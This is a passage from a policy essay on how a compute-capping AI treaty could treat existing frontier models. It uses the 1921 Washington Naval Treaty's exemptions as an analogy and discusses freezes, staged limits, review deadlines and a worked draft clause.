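| Japan | *Mutsu* | Older tonnage |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia* | *North Dakota* and *Delaware* |
| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons | Three ships of the King George V class, and *Erin* |

Article II of the treaty contains the American and British permissions (copy held by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, 1924). Japan's demand for one ship led to five exemptions, two of them for ships that nobody had begun to build. The three countries still gave up 70 existing or planned ships between them under the treaty.

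The same thing could happen with AI models, and the British case is the most worrying. China had no publicly known model above 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025. If the United States insisted on keeping one, China could reply, as Balfour did for Britain, that it had nothing comparable and must be allowed to train something. The exemption for an old model would then lead to new training above the cap. Drafters should rule out new training as compensation from the start.

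Giving up older ships in exchange for an exemption was reasonable in 1921, because a navy's strength depends partly on its total tonnage. The danger from AI models doesn't add up like this. If one exempt model can help an amateur make a virus, retiring four old chatbots doesn't reduce that danger.

States may also acquire things in order to give them up. Navy General Board reports that Britain formally ordered four huge ships a few weeks before the conference purely as bargaining chips, and that the Treasury never meant to pay for them. Britain then counted them among the tonnage it was giving up. A government that expected an AI agreement could encourage a developer to announce a giant model and later offer to cancel it. To prevent this, the treaty could consider only models that were in public use before negotiations began.

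The choice of ships had little to do with how dangerous they were. Hughes first proposed to finish *Colorado* and *Washington*, then replaced *Washington* with *West Virginia* because the United States had spent more money on *West Virginia*. Governments would probably choose which AI models to exempt in much the same way. The models they most want to keep will often be the newest and strongest, and a named exemption lets them stay in use without any test.

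A rule could instead exempt types of use. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the technical body authorize exceptions to the training limits for purposes such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, though either the United States or China can veto them. An earlier version, on the website If Anyone Builds It, required a two-thirds vote of the council for such exceptions. Governments would find it harder to turn a medical exemption into a matter of national pride. But exempting by use suits specialized models much better than general ones, because the same chatbot may summarize a hospital's records and help someone write malicious code.

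### Keeping old models in use but freezing them

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, everyone may keep using existing models, but any further training of them counts as post-training. The draft forbids post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^23 FLOP need the inspectors' approval and may use only techniques on an approved list.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the models in use. Many are open-weight, so no one can recall them, but governments can still prevent large modifications. People would keep the benefits of current AI. Scher and colleagues also want the draft to be politically achievable, and they describe its permissive parts as an attempt to balance costs and benefits.

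The limit leaves room for modest changes. For DeepSeek-V3, 10^23 FLOP would cover about 450 billion more tokens of training, or 3% of the original amount. That is probably plenty for correcting a safety fault or updating what the model knows. Turning V3 into DeepSeek-R1 took about ten times as much compute, by a rough estimate, so a developer could not make another change of that size. The European Commission sets a much higher threshold for modifications. It treats whoever modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, or 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.

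The freeze is even tighter for bigger models, with a limit of about 0.02% of the compute used for Grok-3. But the limit applies only to training, so better prompting could still make a frozen model more capable.

The argument about open weights still holds in late 2026 for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120B and the newer open Chinese models. It doesn't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra or Anthropic's strongest Claude models, because their developers could switch them off. Keeping those models in use is justified only if they are safe enough.

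In 2025, Scher and colleagues designed the freeze for a world where that was true. They warned that models that are dangerous in use would also need controls on their use, which are more invasive than controls on training.

The evidence since then is mixed. METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July to be low, but OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra and the UK's network tests make the warning more pressing. The freeze depends on the assumption that every model now in use is harmless. This evidence makes that assumption hard to accept, though it doesn't prove that a current model could cause a catastrophe.

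Delay makes this worse, because the freeze protects whatever models exist on the day the agreement takes effect. A freeze agreed in mid-2025 would have preserved models much weaker than those of December 2026. Drafters could limit this effect by permitting only models that were in public use before a fixed date. They could also restrict the strongest closed models, for example by banning their use in AI research.

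### Simple limits first, assessments later

States could also adopt a crude rule now and replace it when evaluators are ready. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project proposed such a sequence for the United States in August 2026. They worked out their ideas in about a week and call them tentative. The ideas mostly concern new development, but the sequence is still useful to someone drafting a clause on old models.

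The sequence begins with a temporary pause on improving the strongest models, including those that companies use only internally. The government could enforce the pause by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. Existing models would therefore stay on sale, as they would under the freeze.

After that, the government would choose between two longer-lasting limits. It could require companies to devote, for example, at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety work that they publish. Or it could limit which models companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could not then use a model that finished training in August 2026 for AI research until May 2027. A treaty could apply the same rule to existing models. Regulators would need to know only when a model finished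 training, but age is a rough guide to safety, and a dangerous model would become available for research once it was old enough.

The last stage sets a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors enforce. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the best system if governments ran it well, because companies would have a direct reason to make their AI safer. They put it last because it takes more preparation and depends on subjective judgments, which also make it easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

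Their example of a limit shows how much would depend on those judgments. They suggest that a company might have to keep existential risk below 1% a month. A company exactly at that limit for a year would create a total risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%. Few governments would knowingly accept that, but an assessor would find it very hard to show whether the true monthly figure was 1% or 0.1%.

A plan to start with a simple rule and add better assessments later can fail if the later stage never arrives. Governments may stop paying for the assessments once the simple rule is in force, and the companies it favors will want to keep it. Preparation for the later stage is also far from finished. In the European Commission's undated *Call for participants*, the AI Office asks experts for advice on evaluating models with systemic risk. A deadline helps only if the states decide in advance what happens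 if they miss it.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how eight earlier treaties or groups of treaties end. None specifies conditions under which the whole treaty lapses. They mostly explain how a dissatisfied state can leave. Finke recommends that an AI agreement run for five years, during which a new organization proposes conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the states would have to accept them. If the states could not agree within five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

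The idea comes from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on binding limits. Finke would set the limits first, because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer. A state could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built leading AI data center took about that long to construct, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

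This arrangement has a weakness at the end of the fifth year, because an extension requires agreement. A state that wants the limits to lapse can reject every proposed condition and then refuse to extend. Finke also acknowledges that a fixed end date gives lobbyists a target and lets developers prepare to resume at full speed.

Finke's conditions concern the limit on new training, but a similar body could decide when sealed models may return. If no one may train a larger model, one sealed for five years could still be among the strongest when it returned, unless algorithms had improved. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, matching a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take only about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP after five years. A developer could then almost match it within a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and keeping the original sealed would achieve little. A withdrawal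 should therefore have an expiry date, unless the agreement also stops research on algorithms.

### A worked clause

The following clause combines parts of these designs for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The numbers are illustrative.

1. On day 1, developers and hosting companies stop using every above-cap model for AI research and accept no new customers for it. By day 180 they end all other use of any such model that the agency has not cleared, and developers seal the weights of closed models.
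2. The agency reviews 15 models. American developers nominate five, Chinese developers five and developers elsewhere two. The agency chooses three widely used open-weight models. All 15 must have been in public use before negotiations began, and no state may train a new model above the cap as compensation.
3. The agency decides on each model by day 180. If it has not decided by then, the model goes out of use. A state may object to a clearance only by showing that the model failed a published test.
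4. A cleared model stays out of AI research, keeps the safeguards that reviewers tested, and receives no more than 10^23 FLOP of further training in total. The agency may suspend it on evidence of danger.
5. A clearance lasts two years, and the developer may apply to renew it. For models that the agency never reviewed, the withdrawal ends after five years if the states have agreed on conditions for their return, and otherwise after seven. A model that failed its review stays withdrawn until it passes one.

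The short list makes the deadline realistic. Five teams that each take six weeks per review can finish 15 models in 18 weeks, or 126 days. That leaves 54 days before the deadline for late files and objections.

The third paragraph treats silence from the agency as refusal, whereas MIRI's earlier treaty treated it as approval for new training runs. In that version, published on If Anyone Builds It, the authority had 30 days to respond but could extend the period as often as it liked. MIRI's later draft requires written approval. Refusal by default is safer for existing models, but it lets a short-staffed agency remove a model by doing nothing. Drafters could soften the effect by giving hospitals and other essential users 60 more days when the agency caused the delay.

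Objections are restricted because a free vote would let either the home state or its rival control the result. The states will still argue about who gets the 15 places, and a country with only one important model may feel cheated. But they would have that argument only once, and each place guarantees only a review, not an exemption like the one Japan won for *Mutsu*.

The earlier example had 80 above-cap models, 8 of them dangerous, and a review that catches 80% of dangerous models and clears 90% of safe ones. If the 15 models on the list account for 80% of all use, in equal shares, and two of them are dangerous, reviewers would clear an average of 11.7 safe models and 0.4 dangerous ones under the clause. About 60 safe models would go out of use, but customers would keep roughly 65% of what they used before. Reviewing all 80 would leave 1.6 dangerous models in use. If four of the 15 were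 dangerous, which is plausible because the most popular models are often the strongest, the clause would leave 0.8 dangerous models in use.

OpenAI hasn't confirmed how much compute it used to train GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, so this example assumes more than 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI would have to stop using the model to develop others on day 1, and then decide whether to nominate it.

Suppose OpenAI can nominate only one model because all American developers share five places. If Astra is worth 10 points and has a 40% chance of passing, nominating it has an expected value of 4 points. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol is worth 5 points and has a 90% chance, nominating it has an expected value of 4.5. OpenAI would then nominate Sol and let Astra be withdrawn. Scarce places give developers a reason to nominate models they believe are safe, which a review of every model would not do.

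If OpenAI nominated Astra anyway, reviewers would find, as the UK institute did, that it can break into a hardened network. They would then try to defeat its safeguards. If the safeguards held, Astra could stay in use for two years with its present limits on advanced cyber work, but OpenAI could not use it for AI research. If the safeguards failed, or the agency ran out of time, customers would lose Astra on day 180 and OpenAI would seal the weights. If Astra had failed its review, it would not return simply because five or seven years had passed. It would have to pass a new review, perhaps with better safeguards.

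**DeepSeek-R1**, an open-weight model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so it is also above the cap. DeepSeek could nominate it, or the agency could choose it as one of the three open-weight models. Reviewers would ignore its safeguards, since anyone can remove them, and test only its capabilities. If it fell well short of being able to do any of the dangerous tasks, hosting companies could keep offering it, and the verdict would also cover lightly modified copies. Inspectors at the large data centers would enforce the limit on further training.

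If R1 could do one of the dangerous tasks, hosting companies and large data centers would have to stop running it by day 180. Private copies would remain, but governments would know which danger to prepare for. That is why three places are reserved for open-weight models.
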